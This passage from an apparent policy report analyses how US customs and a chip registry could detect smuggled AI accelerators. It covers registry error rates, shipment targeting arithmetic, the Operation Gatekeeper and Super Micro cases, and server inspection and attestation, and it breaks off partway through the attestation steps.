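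### Registers that officials already use for other goods

The European Union recently built a system similar to the electronic part of this check. Its digital product passport is an online record of a product's origin, contents and compliance with EU rules. The passport registry and a testing environment went live on 20 July 2026, according to CDX's *EU Digital Product Passport*. Mondaq's *Key Development In The EU Digital Product Passport* explains that customs officers can use the registry to confirm electronically that an import has a valid passport and a commodity code before they release it for sale in the EU. There are no results to judge yet, because the first passports, for certain large batteries, become compulsory only on 18 February 2027. The procedures around the check may also change, because the EU adopted a new customs code in September 2026 (EUR-Lex, *Regulation (EU) 2026/2108*,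 2026).

The Brussels Times' *EU unveils digital passport registry to track products from origin to reuse* reports that the EU's central registry holds identifiers and basic data about digital product passports, while companies or their service providers keep the product information. A chip registry could ease companies' worries about secrecy in the same way, with a small central index for customs and fuller records elsewhere. It could also check the identity of companies that register, as the EU does according to PwC's *What businesses need to know*.

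The passport itself is a poor model for tracking accelerators. It shows whether a product meets EU rules, and customs doesn't use it to find out who owns the product now. For some goods, one passport may cover a whole model or batch, so any number of smuggled units would match it. The customs check also applies when goods enter the EU market, so it would miss a server that was only being transferred between flights in Frankfurt. Mondaq lists information technology among the product groups the registry will support, so the EU could eventually require passports for AI servers. To be useful for export control, those passports would also need to record ownership and location.

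American customs officers already check the identification numbers of used vehicles leaving the country. For a car going by sea or air, the exporter must present the car and its original title certificate, or a certified copy, at least 72 hours before export. At a land border, the papers must arrive 72 hours ahead, but the car can come later. If a lender has a claim on the car, the exporter also needs a signed letter from the lender that gives the car's identification number and permits the export. Officers then decide whether the papers are authentic.

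The 72-hour deadline and the idea behind the lender's letter would both suit accelerators well. The registry could ask the registered holder to approve any export filed by someone else, which would catch a thief or smuggler who had copied the serial numbers of another company's chips. Requiring exporters to present the hardware every time would be harder, because an officer can read a car's number through the windscreen, but an accelerator's number is usually inside a server.

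Vehicle records also improve without much effort from officials because owners report stolen cars to get them back. A chip registry would lack this advantage, since a company that has secretly sold its accelerators to a smuggler has every reason to leave the record alone. The vehicle penalties would also be far too small for chips. The fine is $500 for failing to follow the procedure and up to $10,000 for knowingly exporting a stolen vehicle or one with an altered number, while a single smuggled H100 can sell for around $50,000.

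Pakistan's telecommunications regulator enforces its register of mobile phones through the mobile networks, which block phones that stay unregistered beyond a grace period. Every phone has an identification number (IMEI) that the network can read. Commercial importers register the numbers of the phones they bring in, and travellers can register a phone and pay any duty after they arrive. The regulator credits the system with an increase in legal imports and local assembly, though Pakistan also introduced incentives for phone manufacturers during the same period. Some sellers evade the system by copying a registered phone's number onto a smuggled one.

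Blocking works because a phone is not much use without a mobile network, and the networks must obey the Pakistani government. An accelerator in a Chinese data centre can run without contacting any company or government that would enforce an American registry. The United States could ask manufacturers to deny support and software updates to unregistered chips, which would make them less attractive but leave them working. The border check therefore matters more for the United States than for Pakistan, because American officials may have no way to disable a chip they miss.

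### False mismatches

A legitimate shipment can fail the check because the registry is wrong. An owner may forget to report a sale, or a clerk may mistype a serial number. Legal changes can also cause errors. Morrison Foerster notes that the November 2026 export rule has a conditional 30-day exemption for some shipments already in transit. Software that didn't account for the exemption would flag lawful shipments.

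Unreported repairs would add to the errors. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia A100 and H100 chips at an American supercomputing centre, which found that about 0.45 per cent needed replacing each year. If an owner never reported these replacements, about 7 per cent of eight-accelerator servers would contain at least one unrecorded accelerator after two years. This would mainly affect second-hand servers, since new ones come straight from the builder.

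Nobody knows what the overall error rate in a chip registry would be. Suppose that 0.5 per cent of records contain an error that causes a mismatch, and that each error is independent of the others. The chance that any one record is correct is 0.995. The chance that all 64 records in a consignment are correct is 0.995 multiplied by itself 64 times:

0.995^64 ≈ 0.726

So the chance of at least one false mismatch is 1 − 0.726, or about 27 per cent. If a fraction *p* of records are wrong and a consignment contains *n* accelerators, the chance is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. At the same error rate, it is about 4 per cent for one eight-accelerator server and over 99 per cent for 1,000 accelerators. For 64 accelerators, the chance falls to 1 per cent only if no more than about one record in 6,400 is wrong.

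False mismatches would also make the real ones harder to find. If there were 10,000 consignments of 64 accelerators a year, and 100 involved smuggling that caused a mismatch, the other 9,900 would produce about 2,700 false mismatches. Only about one mismatch in 28 would involve smuggling. BIS would need to investigate more than 50 consignments a week, and its staff might start to assume that every mismatch was a clerical error.

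One remedy is to let a consignment through if it has only a few mismatches. Another is to give exporters time to correct the records before departure. The table compares these rules for a 64-accelerator consignment, again assuming that 0.5 per cent of records are wrong. The last row assumes that exporters correct nine errors in ten.

| Rule | Honest consignments stopped | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
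| Stop for any mismatch | 27% | Too many false alerts |
| Allow one mismatch | 4.1% | A smuggler can add one accelerator to each consignment |
| Allow two mismatches | 0.4% | A smuggler can add two |
| Stop for any mismatch left after a correction window | 3.2% | A smuggler can use the window to test serial numbers |

If one mismatch were allowed per consignment, a reseller that sent 500 consignments a year could move 500 smuggled accelerators, worth about $25 million at $50,000 each. A percentage limit would prevent smugglers from gaining by splitting shipments, but it would allow large shippers more mismatches per consignment. A limit of 2 per cent allows no mismatches in a consignment of eight accelerators, one in a consignment of 64 and 20 in a consignment of 1,000.

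The correction window stops slightly fewer honest consignments than allowing one mismatch would, without also allowing smugglers one mismatch. In the example of 10,000 consignments, it would cut false alerts from about 2,700 to about 310, so roughly one alert in four would be real. This assumes that no smuggler could use the window to correct a mismatch.

A correction window also works better than a rule allowing one or two mismatches when errors occur together. If a clerk pastes the wrong column into a spreadsheet, all 64 serial numbers may fail at once. Allowing one or two mismatches would not help the exporter, who could fix the whole spreadsheet within the window. Such clusters would also make the share of affected consignments lower than 27 per cent for the same number of wrong records.

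A smuggler could abuse the window by submitting different serial numbers until some matched. To make this harder, the registry should return only the type of mismatch, not the contents of the record. BIS should also review exporters who repeatedly change their lists. Only the registered holder should be able to correct the holder or location, with evidence such as a repair invoice. Nobody should be able to clear a scrapped or duplicate serial number just by editing the list.

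Some corrections, such as fixing a misspelled company name, could wait until after departure. The regulations already let filers change an export filing, and CBP can demand that a carrier bring back high-risk cargo under the terms of its bond, a financial guarantee. But the carrier may be unable to return servers once the buyer has collected them, so waiting is too risky when a serial number is unexplained.

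Preventing errors would take less work than investigating them. Phone identification numbers and North American vehicle numbers include a check digit calculated from the other characters, which lets software catch most typing mistakes. Accelerator manufacturers use their own serial-number formats, so the registry could issue an additional number with a check digit. Builders could also send serial numbers directly from their production records, so nobody would have to type them.

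### Shipments declared as something else

If an exporter declares accelerators as network switches, AES has no serial numbers to check against the registry and still issues a transaction number. Car thieves exploit the same weakness in the vehicle system when they put a stolen car in a container and declare it as furniture.

Even a truthful description doesn't prove what is in the crates, because the software checks the filing against the registry, not the goods. An exporter could list 64 properly registered accelerators and pack 72. It could also list the serial numbers of accelerators in a data centre in Texas. An automatic message to the registered holder would expose the borrowed serial numbers if the holder was honest, but it wouldn't reveal the 8 extra accelerators.

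BIS could make lying riskier by asking about accelerators in more filings. It could require anyone exporting a server or computer board to give the serial numbers of any accelerators inside or state that there are none. A false statement would then be easier to prosecute than a vague description. The question would burden many exporters who have never handled an AI accelerator, and a smuggler could still avoid it by declaring something other than computer equipment. Catching those shipments would depend on other evidence that the description is false, such as a weight or price that doesn't fit it.

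## Choosing which shipments to open

Customs officers can confirm that a shipment is misdescribed only by opening it. They can open very few crates, so they have to choose carefully which ones to open.

### How much cargo officers examine

CBP counts more than 11 million containers arriving by sea each year, about as many by truck and 2.7 million by rail. Parcels are far more numerous. CBP counted about 1.36 billion low-value shipments in fiscal 2024, the last full year in which goods worth up to $800 could enter duty-free. AI accelerators often travel by air. The airlines' trade association, IATA, says air freight carries less than 1 per cent of world trade by volume but about a third by value.

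Accelerators make up a tiny share of shipments. In October 2025, Jensen Huang said that Nvidia had shipped 6 million Blackwell chips in four quarters. He counted the two pieces of silicon in each package separately, so customers received about 3 million accelerators. These would fill about 375,000 crates worldwide if they were packed in eight-accelerator servers, one server to a crate.

People often say that customs inspects 2 per cent of containers, or 5 per cent. These figures come from different places and measure different things:

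- The 5 per cent figure matches a 2016 report by the Congressional Budget Office on sea containers bound for the United States. It is roughly the share that went through an X-ray or gamma-ray scanner. Officers opened fewer.
- The UN Office on Drugs and Crime has used a figure of under 2 per cent for containers worldwide. The Department of Homeland Security has also used 2 per cent, but for the passenger cars it scanned at the Mexican border.
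- Europol, the EU's police agency, said in 2023 that authorities could inspect between 2 and 10 per cent of the containers passing through EU ports.

None of these rates is specific to electronics or to American exports, which matter most for a US chip registry. CBP does not appear to publish an export rate. It is probably lower than the import rate, since duties, drugs and weapons give officers reasons to concentrate on imports.

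Airlines and their contractors must screen all cargo on passenger flights and, since 2021, on international cargo flights. They screen for explosives, so a server with a false description on its waybill can still pass.

### Signals in the paperwork

Targeting means using data about shipments to choose which ones to open. CBP has software for this, the Automated Targeting System, which compares cargo data, including export filings, with rules and intelligence. CBP keeps the rules secret, but court cases and trade records suggest what a rule for accelerators might include.

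One signal is a little-known buyer that orders far more chips than it has a clear use for. In *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, Grunewald (2026) observes this pattern in most of the alleged smuggling cases. He gives the example of a Bangkok firm that reportedly received about $2.5 billion worth of Super Micro servers. The servers would have needed over 100 megawatts of data centre capacity, and Thailand has only a few hundred megawatts in total. An export filing contains nothing about electricity, so a customs officer would not spot this mismatch, but BIS could ask about power supply when it considers a licence.

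A rule that flagged every new company buying expensive servers would flag many honest ones, because much of the AI cloud industry is only a few years old. It would also miss smugglers who waited until their companies were no longer new. Megaspeed, a Singaporean company founded in 2023, became an official Nvidia partner. US officials suspect it of smuggling, which it denies.

A check that compares a shipment's description with its weight and value is harder to evade. In October 2026, US prosecutors charged the owner of Earthmade Computer with conspiring to smuggle more than $300 million in servers to China. According to Outlook India's *Restricted AI Chips, Third-Country Routes*, one shipment to Kuala Lumpur contained 27 servers worth about $7.6 million, or about $280,000 each. If they weighed 130 kilograms each, like Nvidia's H100 server, they were worth roughly $2,200 a kilogram. Few things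 an exporter might plausibly call "computer parts" are both that heavy and that valuable.

A smuggler can make a shipment look ordinary by declaring a low value, such as $3,000 for a 130-kilogram crate described as cables. But someone shipping $280,000 worth of hardware will usually want to insure it for more than $3,000. Customs can therefore look for false declarations by comparing the declared value with the insured value, if it can get both.

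Some shippers leave the figures out. In trade records, the non-profit research group C4ADS (2026) found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. Some high-value shipments lacked entries for weight, freight or insurance and had suspiciously round import values, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*. Round values alone are a weak signal, because people also use them when honestly estimating the value of second-hand equipment.

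Product names can also reveal a suspicious shipment. All Eyes on Wagner (2025), an open-source investigation group, found two consignments that a Malaysian logistics firm exported in February and March 2025. One was labelled "A100 GPU baseboard" and the other "Geforce graphics NVIDIA H100". The second product does not exist, since the H100 is not one of Nvidia's GeForce gaming cards. Software that checks labels against an official list of models would catch this error immediately, although a clerk could make the same error by accident.

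These examples are biased because researchers can only search trade records for shipments whose senders named the chip, so their evidence comes from smugglers who were careless or thought nobody was looking. A targeting rule built from it would probably do worse against someone who wrote "electrical components". Associated Press' *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026) reports that the senders of 30 servers seized in October 2026 used that description.

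A shipment's route is limited evidence of smuggling, because chips sometimes take odd routes for legitimate reasons. *The Great Transshipment Scam* (White House, 2026), a report about tariff evasion, describes logistics hubs where companies mainly consolidate, relabel and re-invoice goods before sending them on. An accelerator that passes through such a hub for no commercial reason is worth inspecting. But some chips fly from Taiwan to Vietnam for testing, and a smuggler can give the same explanation.

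Timing is also an imperfect sign of smuggling, because honest buyers rush to beat new export controls too. One Hong Kong importer in the C4ADS records traded $8.7 million worth of chips in a single day in March 2025, shortly before the US tightened its controls. Tom's Hardware reported a surge in Taiwanese computer shipments to Malaysia that spring, ahead of another planned US rule.

The November 2026 licence requirement for Malaysia and four other countries makes one routing check much simpler. If an export filing lists accelerators for Malaysia with neither a licence nor an exemption, software can reject it without anyone judging whether the route looks strange. The rule may also shift shipments to other routes, which would make the old routing signals out of date.

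Freight forwarders are perhaps the best lead, because smugglers need someone to move the goods and may use the same firm again. A forwarder also appears in many filings, which gives officers more history to check than a shell company created last month. However, a large forwarder handles thousands of legitimate shipments, and officers could not inspect them all. It makes more sense to flag shipments that combine a forwarder from an earlier seizure, a new customer and a heavy crate of electronics.

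### Operation Gatekeeper

The US Department of Justice announced Operation Gatekeeper on 8 December 2025. Texas businessman Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, had pleaded guilty in October to smuggling and unlawful exports. According to court documents summarised by the department, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025.

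The Wire China used the court documents to reconstruct one order. On 15 January 2025, Fortune Global wired Hao Global $1.5 million. Two days later, Hsu paid Lenovo the same amount as a deposit on a $55.6 million order for 300 baseboards, which would hold 800 H100s and 1,600 H200s. He falsely told Lenovo that the end user was an AI company in Thailand. The order was split into three transactions, and Hsu was to collect the first 32 baseboards from Lenovo's distribution centre in February, but the order never reached its buyer.

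Lenovo handed the goods over inside the United States, so its sales record named a Thai end user, but someone else would write the export filing. Nobody routinely compares the two. With a chip registry, Lenovo would have registered every accelerator with Thailand as the intended destination, and BIS could have asked Hsu a month later why no export to Thailand had appeared. This check works even if the export filing is entirely false, because it relies on the absence of a filing for Thailand.

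Prosecutors charged two other businessmen, Benlin Yuan and Fanyue Gong. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter's (2025) account of the charging documents, the two conspired independently with employees of a Hong Kong logistics company and a Chinese AI company. Mondaq reports that the network gave false contents and destinations on export paperwork and relabelled the chips with an invented brand. TechRadar's *DoJ takes down sophisticated network smuggling $160m worth of AI chips* gives the brand as "SANDKYAN" and reports that the paperwork called the goods generic computer parts.

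The relabelling would fool an officer who opened the crate but only read the sticker. However, a brand with no website, customs history or other customers is itself suspicious, and officers can easily check for these. Small electronics brands often come and go, so an unfamiliar name would be much stronger evidence when combined with a high weight or a suspicious forwarder.

The government seized $50 million in Nvidia technology and cash, according to MLex's *US authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network* (2025). That figure combines hardware and cash, so it doesn't show how many chips officials recovered. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) lists 1,776 chips from Hao Global that are believed to have reached China, based on the plea deal. At about $23,000 per chip, the average price in the Lenovo order, $160 million would buy about 6,900 chips. By this rough calculation,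 perhaps three-quarters of the chips never arrived, though prices varied.

CyberScoop reports that BIS investigators wrote affidavits in the case. Information from an investigation is more useful to customs than almost any pattern in the data. Once officers know a suspect's name, they can search for that person's companies and forwarders, and they largely avoid having to find one crate in a million.

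### The arithmetic of rare events

Without such a tip, targeting has the same base-rate problem as the registry check, because smuggling is so rare that false alarms outnumber real hits. In a hypothetical year, 500 of 1,000,000 electronics consignments hide accelerators. A targeting rule flags 60 per cent of those 500 and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest.

- Smuggled consignments flagged: 500 × 0.60 = 300
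- Honest consignments flagged: 999,500 × 0.01 = 9,995
- Total flagged: 10,295
- Share of flagged consignments that are smuggled: 300 ÷ 10,295 = 2.9 per cent

In general, if a fraction *p* of consignments are smuggled, and the rule flags a fraction *s* of those and *f* of the honest ones, the share of flagged consignments that are smuggled is *ps* ÷ (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*). When *p* is tiny, this share depends heavily on *f*. The table repeats the calculation with *f* at 0.1 per cent and compares both rules with opening 10,295 crates at random. Each examination is assumed to take six hours, and each officer to work 1,800 hours a year.

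| | 1% wrongly flagged | 0.1% wrongly flagged | Random choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Crates opened | 10,295 | about 1,300 | 10,295 |
| Smuggled consignments found | 300 | 300 | about 5 |
| Share of openings that find something | 2.9% | 23% | 0.05% |
| Officer-years | 34 | 4.3 | 34 |

A hit rate of 2.9 per cent is nearly 60 times better than chance. If the average smuggled consignment held 64 accelerators worth $50,000 each, the 300 hits would be worth $960 million. Thirty-four officers might cost $7 million a year. The larger cost would fall on the 9,995 honest exporters whose crates were held for a day or missed a flight.

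Cutting the false-flag rate to 0.1 per cent would be difficult. The rule would have to clear 999 of every 1,000 honest consignments, including those with new companies, odd routes or badly written descriptions, while still catching 300 smugglers. A rule that flags fewer honest consignments normally misses more smuggling too.

Officers could save time by reading a flagged consignment's documents before deciding whether to open the crate. Suppose this review takes 15 minutes per consignment and clears nine in ten of the legitimate ones, but also mistakenly clears one in ten of the smuggled ones. Officers would then open about 1,270 crates and find 270 smuggled consignments. The total work would fall from 34 officer-years to under six. This estimate is probably optimistic, because the officer would see much the same data as the software and might be fooled by the same forged invoice.

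### Officers and money

Thirty-four officer-years is not much for CBP as a whole, which has roughly 26,000 officers at ports of entry and an annual budget of around $20 billion. In 2025 Congress provided money to hire 5,000 more officers. But most officers at ports of entry deal with travellers and incoming goods, and the extra work would be concentrated at a few cargo airports, often in the hours before a flight. Adding officers elsewhere, such as at land crossings, would not help with it.

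BIS's budget in fiscal 2025 was about $191 million, roughly 1 per cent of CBP's. The Trump administration requested $450 million for fiscal 2027, but Avellar and Grunewald say even this would not fully close the gap between BIS's resources and its responsibilities. They also describe the agency's technology as outdated.

BIS's capacity to investigate matters for targeting because, for each hit, the agency has to establish who owned the chips and whether they needed a licence, then trace the buyer. Three hundred hits a year would mean about six new cases a week, many involving foreign shell companies, so CBP could easily find more smuggled accelerators than BIS could investigate.

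### Why some checks should be random

If officers spent all their time on the consignments with the highest scores, they would learn nothing about the ones they had not flagged. In the example above, the rule misses 200 smuggled consignments, and opening flagged consignments would not reveal them. If smugglers switched to a new route, the hit rate on the old one would fall, and officials might conclude that smuggling had declined.

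Smugglers can also test the rule. A group could send ten crates with slightly different descriptions, see which ones customs opens, and then use a description that got through for the valuable shipment. If customs also opens some crates at random, no description is completely safe. CBP already reviews a random sample of import entries to estimate how well importers comply with trade law.

Random checks across all electronics would take a lot of officers' time. If 500 in a million consignments were smuggled, a random sample of 2,000 would contain one on average, with a 37 per cent chance of containing none. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one, officers would need to open about 6,000 consignments, which would take 20 officer-years.

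Sampling from a narrower group works better. Suppose that 50,000 of the consignments are heavy computer equipment going by air to a handful of countries, and that 300 of the smuggled ones are among them. Opening about 500 at random would then give a 95 per cent chance of at least one hit and take less than two officer-years. That would still be too few hits to estimate smuggling precisely, but enough to reveal a large gap in the targeting rule. A smaller sample from outside the group would guard against smugglers declaring their servers as other goods, such as furniture.

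### Comparing two countries' trade figures

Governments can also look for smuggling by comparing trade records, without examining particular shipments. When goods go from Malaysia to China, Malaysia records an export and China records an import, so the two totals should be similar. Isabel Juniewicz compared them for Epoch AI in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, and found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

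The direction of the gap is consistent with smugglers declaring servers falsely when they leave Malaysia and truthfully when they arrive in China. Malaysia has required permits for exporting high-performance American AI chips since 2025, which gives smugglers a reason to lie on export. They have less reason to lie on arrival because selling export-controlled chips is not illegal within China, according to Epoch AI.

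The number of chips in the $3.2 billion gap depends on their price. At about $280,000 per server, as in the Earthmade shipment, the gap would be about 11,400 servers, or 91,000 accelerators if each server held eight. A newer server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips was selling for around $1 million on China's grey market in April 2026, according to a Reuters report cited in TechRadar's *A Chinese reseller is pitching Nvidia B300 servers stored in Malaysia*. At that price, the gap would be about 26,000 accelerators.

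There are several innocent explanations for a gap like this:

- Countries usually record imports by where the goods were made, but exports by where they are going next. If a Malaysian factory sells a server to Hong Kong and the buyer sends it on to Shenzhen, Malaysia may record an export to Hong Kong while China records an import from Malaysia.
- Goods that only pass through a Malaysian free zone may not count as Malaysian exports at all.
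- The two countries may classify the same equipment differently, for example as a server in one and as computer parts in the other.
- Import values usually include freight and insurance, and export values usually don't. This typically explains a gap of several per cent, so it cannot account for one country recording six times as much as the other.

The Council on Foreign Relations notes that trade through Hong Kong traditionally made US figures for imports from China higher than China's figures for its exports to the US. In its analysis, the two countries' figures differed by only 1.3 per cent overall from 2018 to 2024, but this total concealed a large change in the pattern partway through.

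Tariffs also give companies reasons to misreport trade, and gaps in the same direction as Malaysia's appear where AI chips are not the likely cause. Liberty Street Economics, the New York Federal Reserve's research blog, reports that the US now appears to overstate its imports from Vietnam, and from Southeast Asia as a whole, relative to those countries' reported exports. The discrepancy with China runs the other way and has grown enormously since the first trade war, including by $25 billion in the latest year.

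The Malaysian gap is therefore good evidence that something unusual is happening with servers, but weaker evidence that the whole $3.2 billion is smuggled AI chips. A value of around $2,000 per kilogram in China's records would point to AI servers rather than ordinary ones. If the gap also appeared for laptops, smuggled accelerators would be a poor explanation. Adding Hong Kong's figures would show how much of the gap comes from ordinary re-exports.

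Trade figures arrive weeks or months late and can't identify individual crates, so they are mainly useful for deciding where to look. They can still greatly improve targeting. If one consignment in 100 on a suspicious route hid accelerators, rather than one in 2,000, the rule that wrongly flags 1 per cent of innocent consignments would have a hit rate of 38 per cent instead of 2.9 per cent.

### How many chips get through

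This arithmetic depends on how much smuggling there is, which nobody knows precisely. The table gives three estimates, including one that Aqib Zakaria wrote for the newsletter ChinaTalk and the most recent, from Epoch AI, which also reports Zakaria's figures. Some of the estimates are in H100-equivalents, meaning the number of H100s that would have the same computing power as the chips being counted.

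| Estimate | Period | Middle estimate | 90% range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grunewald and Fist | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000 to 800,000 |
| ChinaTalk | Up to the end of 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | Up to the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

Epoch AI's figure corresponds to about 466,000 physical chips and would be about a third of China's total AI computing power. It combines two methods. The first adds up alleged cases of diversion, then adjusts for false allegations and undetected smuggling. The second multiplies the number of sellers in China's grey market by how much each sells. The first method gives a median of about 530,000 H100-equivalents and the second about 700,000.

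The agreement among these estimates is weaker evidence than it seems. ChinaTalk built on the Grunewald and Fist figure, and Epoch AI's second method uses their assumptions about sellers and sales volumes. If those assumptions are wrong, all three estimates will be wrong in the same direction.

The detection rate is the other big uncertainty. Epoch AI assumes that about a quarter of diverted computing power has been detected. It bases this partly on an analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, which is reasonable but is not evidence about chips. Its main text gives a range of 10 to 80 per cent, while a note gives 10 to 60 per cent.

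Super Micro (about 141,000) and Megaspeed (about 111,000) account for most of the roughly 282,000 H100-equivalents in the list of allegations. The Super Micro indictment alleges $2.5 billion in sales to a front company but specifies only $510 million worth of servers that reached China. The Megaspeed figure is based on about 50,000 chips that Nvidia couldn't find in an audit. Grunewald reports that Nvidia has since said it visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, though it hasn't said how many it found there. If Nvidia is right, the total for known cases would fall by more than a third. Epoch AI's overall estimate would fall by less because its model already allowed for some doubt about Megaspeed.

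However, The Information more recently reported that a network linked to Megaspeed helped move around 240,000 chips, worth at least $7.5 billion, into China. Reuters could not verify the allegation, and it is unclear how many of those chips are also in the earlier cases.

Epoch AI estimates that 280,000 chips were smuggled in 2025 alone, with a range of 110,000 to 751,000. If 500 consignments had carried them all, each would have held 560 accelerators, or 70 servers, close to the 72 servers that Malaysia seized in June 2026. With loads of 70 servers, Epoch AI's range would mean between about 200 and 1,340 smuggled consignments, and the rule that wrongly flags 1 per cent would have a hit rate of 1 to 7 per cent. Smaller loads would raise the hit rate, because there would be more smuggled consignments to find.

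Not all of these consignments would cross the American border under a false description, however. In the Super Micro and Earthmade cases, the alleged lie in the United States was about who would use the servers, which needed to be disguised, if at all, only when they left Southeast Asia. Targeting by weight, value and description may therefore work better in Kuala Lumpur than in Los Angeles.

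## Opening the box and proving which chips are inside

Once a crate has been targeted, the examiner has to establish which model of accelerator is inside and which individual accelerators they are. The model determines whether the goods need a licence and whether "computer parts" was an honest description. The examiner also needs the individual identities to check the goods against the registry, but these are harder to prove because anyone can move a label from one machine to another.

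The table shows how an officer might examine one eight-accelerator server, starting with the quickest steps. The procedure is illustrative, and the times are rough estimates.

| Step | What it can establish | Time | Equipment and skill | How it can mislead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weigh and X-ray | Whether the contents fit the description | 15 to 30 minutes | Scale, cargo scanner, trained image reader | Ballast, or a replica of the right shape |
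| Open and compare with photographs | Type of product and number of modules | 1 hour | Lifting gear, anti-static straps, reference photographs, a short course | Different models can look alike |
| Read labels and serial numbers | Which accelerators these claim to be | 30 minutes | Barcode reader, access to the registry | Moved, copied or altered labels |
| Power on and read the identity in software | Whether the hardware works, and which model and numbers it reports | 1 to 2 hours | Heavy-duty power supply, examiner's own start-up drive, server technician | Altered firmware |
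| Request attestation | Whether the chip holds a particular secret key | 15 minutes more | Laptop with the manufacturer's certificates, same technician | A reply relayed from another chip, or a stolen key |

Together, these steps take three to four hours. The earlier staffing estimate allowed six hours per crate, which would leave some time to move and repack the server. The examiner could often stop early. For example, if the paperwork lists "network switches" and the X-ray shows AI servers, the description is false whatever the serial numbers are.

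### Weighing and X-raying

Weighing takes a few minutes and shows whether a crate is far too heavy or too light for its description. It won't reveal that one module is missing from a 130-kilogram server, because removing it changes the weight by a few kilograms at most. Nor will it expose a replica weighted with steel plates.

An X-ray shows the density and arrangement of the contents. An eight-accelerator server has two rows of four large heat sinks, which look nothing like tea or toys and not much like a network switch. A trained officer could probably recognise the pattern if the scanner had a clear view through the crate.

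Telling accelerator models apart is much harder. Published work shows that X-rays can distinguish chips in a laboratory. Companies that look for counterfeit parts X-ray a suspect component and compare its silicon and internal connections with those of a genuine one. In 2017, researchers at Switzerland's Paul Scherrer Institute published X-ray images of the wiring inside an Intel processor, but they had to cut a sliver about a hundredth of a millimetre wide from the chip to make the images. Neither method is much like scanning a crate at an airport. A customs service would need to test its own scanners on known servers before relying on them to identify models.

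Even a perfect image might not distinguish some models from each other. Nvidia's H800, made for China, uses the same silicon as the H100. The H200 also uses the H100's processor, but with more and faster memory. An officer who needs to know which of these is in a crate will have to open it.

### Opening the server and reading its labels

The official product list could include photographs of each server with its lid off, showing the modules, connectors and label positions. The examiner would count the modules and compare the boards with the photographs, because a replica that looks convincing from the front of a rack may have very little inside.

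The photographs would also help officers detect false brands, such as the "SANDKYAN" labels in one of the Operation Gatekeeper cases. According to Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips*, an undercover agent watched workers relabelling chips in a New Jersey warehouse on 12 May 2025, and federal agents seized more than $30 million worth of equipment the next day. An officer who knew what an Nvidia board looked like could have recognised one despite the false label.

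Serial numbers can appear on the crate, the server's case and each module. The examiner should scan all of them and check that they agree before looking them up in the registry, because a server with the right number on its case might have someone else's modules inside. If a heat sink covers a module's label, it is usually better to read the number in software, because removing the heat sink can damage the chip.

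The photographs and serial numbers together may convince an officer that the shipment contains eight H100 modules, but matching labels don't prove that these are the eight modules in the registry.

### The replica servers in the Super Micro case

The Super Micro indictment, *United States v. Liaw and others*, shows how badly labels can mislead inspectors. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges in *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* that the three defendants staged thousands of the replica servers mentioned earlier. The manufacturer's own auditors saw some of them in August 2025.

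Some of the replicas allegedly appeared again at a later Commerce Department inspection. Prosecutors say surveillance cameras recorded the broker Ting-Wei Sun and another man preparing for it. The two allegedly unpacked the replicas, used a hair dryer to remove and attach labels and serial-number stickers, and repacked them in the manufacturer's boxes. Avellar and Grunewald add that one defendant posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm during the inspection.

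Sun has since pleaded guilty to four counts, according to a court filing of 9 October 2026 reported in AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* reports that the counts include conspiracy to obstruct justice, and that the indictment also accuses him of making false statements to a Commerce officer during the inspection. He is due to be sentenced in September 2027. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* reports that Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro, pleaded not guilty and had a trial date of 2 November 2026, while Ruei-Tsang Chang was still a fugitive. Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer as Singapore probes alleged diversion* reported in mid-November that the allegations had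 not been established in court. Prosecutors did not charge Super Micro.

An examiner could draw several checks from the allegations:

- Turn on a few machines, chosen by the examiner and not by the host. A non-working replica will fail immediately.
- Look for wrinkled labels, stretched print, and glue around the edges. Heat softens the adhesive, so someone with a hair dryer can often lift a sticker in one piece.
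- Compare the sticker with the number that the machine reports in software.
- Check the identity of everyone who is helping with the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald suggest getting their names and credentials in advance.

The real servers allegedly travelled to China in unmarked boxes after a logistics company repacked them. Tom's Hardware reports that the stickers on the replicas came from the real servers. If so, a customs officer who opened one of those boxes might have found a working AI server with no serial number. The missing sticker would have been a good reason to turn the server on.

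### Turning the server on

The examiner should start the server from a drive that customs controls, because the owner could have altered the installed software to display any serial number. Disconnecting the server's own drives also protects any customer data on them. A standard Nvidia command then lists the model and identifying numbers of all eight accelerators within seconds.

A short calculation can then test whether each chip performs like its reported model. A weak chip that reports itself as an H100 will be far too slow. This test is good at exposing replicas and cheap substitutes, but it can't distinguish one H100 from another. It can also miss a chip more powerful than declared if someone has set it to run slowly.

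Numbers reported by software are more trustworthy than a sticker, but firmware, the low-level software stored on the hardware, can be altered too. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) makes a similar point about the counters that record an H100's activity, which firmware can access and which Nvidia designed for debugging, not to resist tampering. An examiner who suspects a skilled smuggler therefore needs evidence that doesn't depend on the serial number the firmware reports.

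### How attestation works

Attestation provides that evidence by making the chip prove it holds a secret key. Nvidia's published description of the H100 covers the first four steps below. The last step would need a registry.

1. During manufacture, Nvidia gives each chip its own pair of matching keys. It stores the private key permanently inside the chip and signs a certificate for the public key, which anyone may see.
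2. The examiner's laptop generates a long random number, called a challenge, and sends it to the chip.
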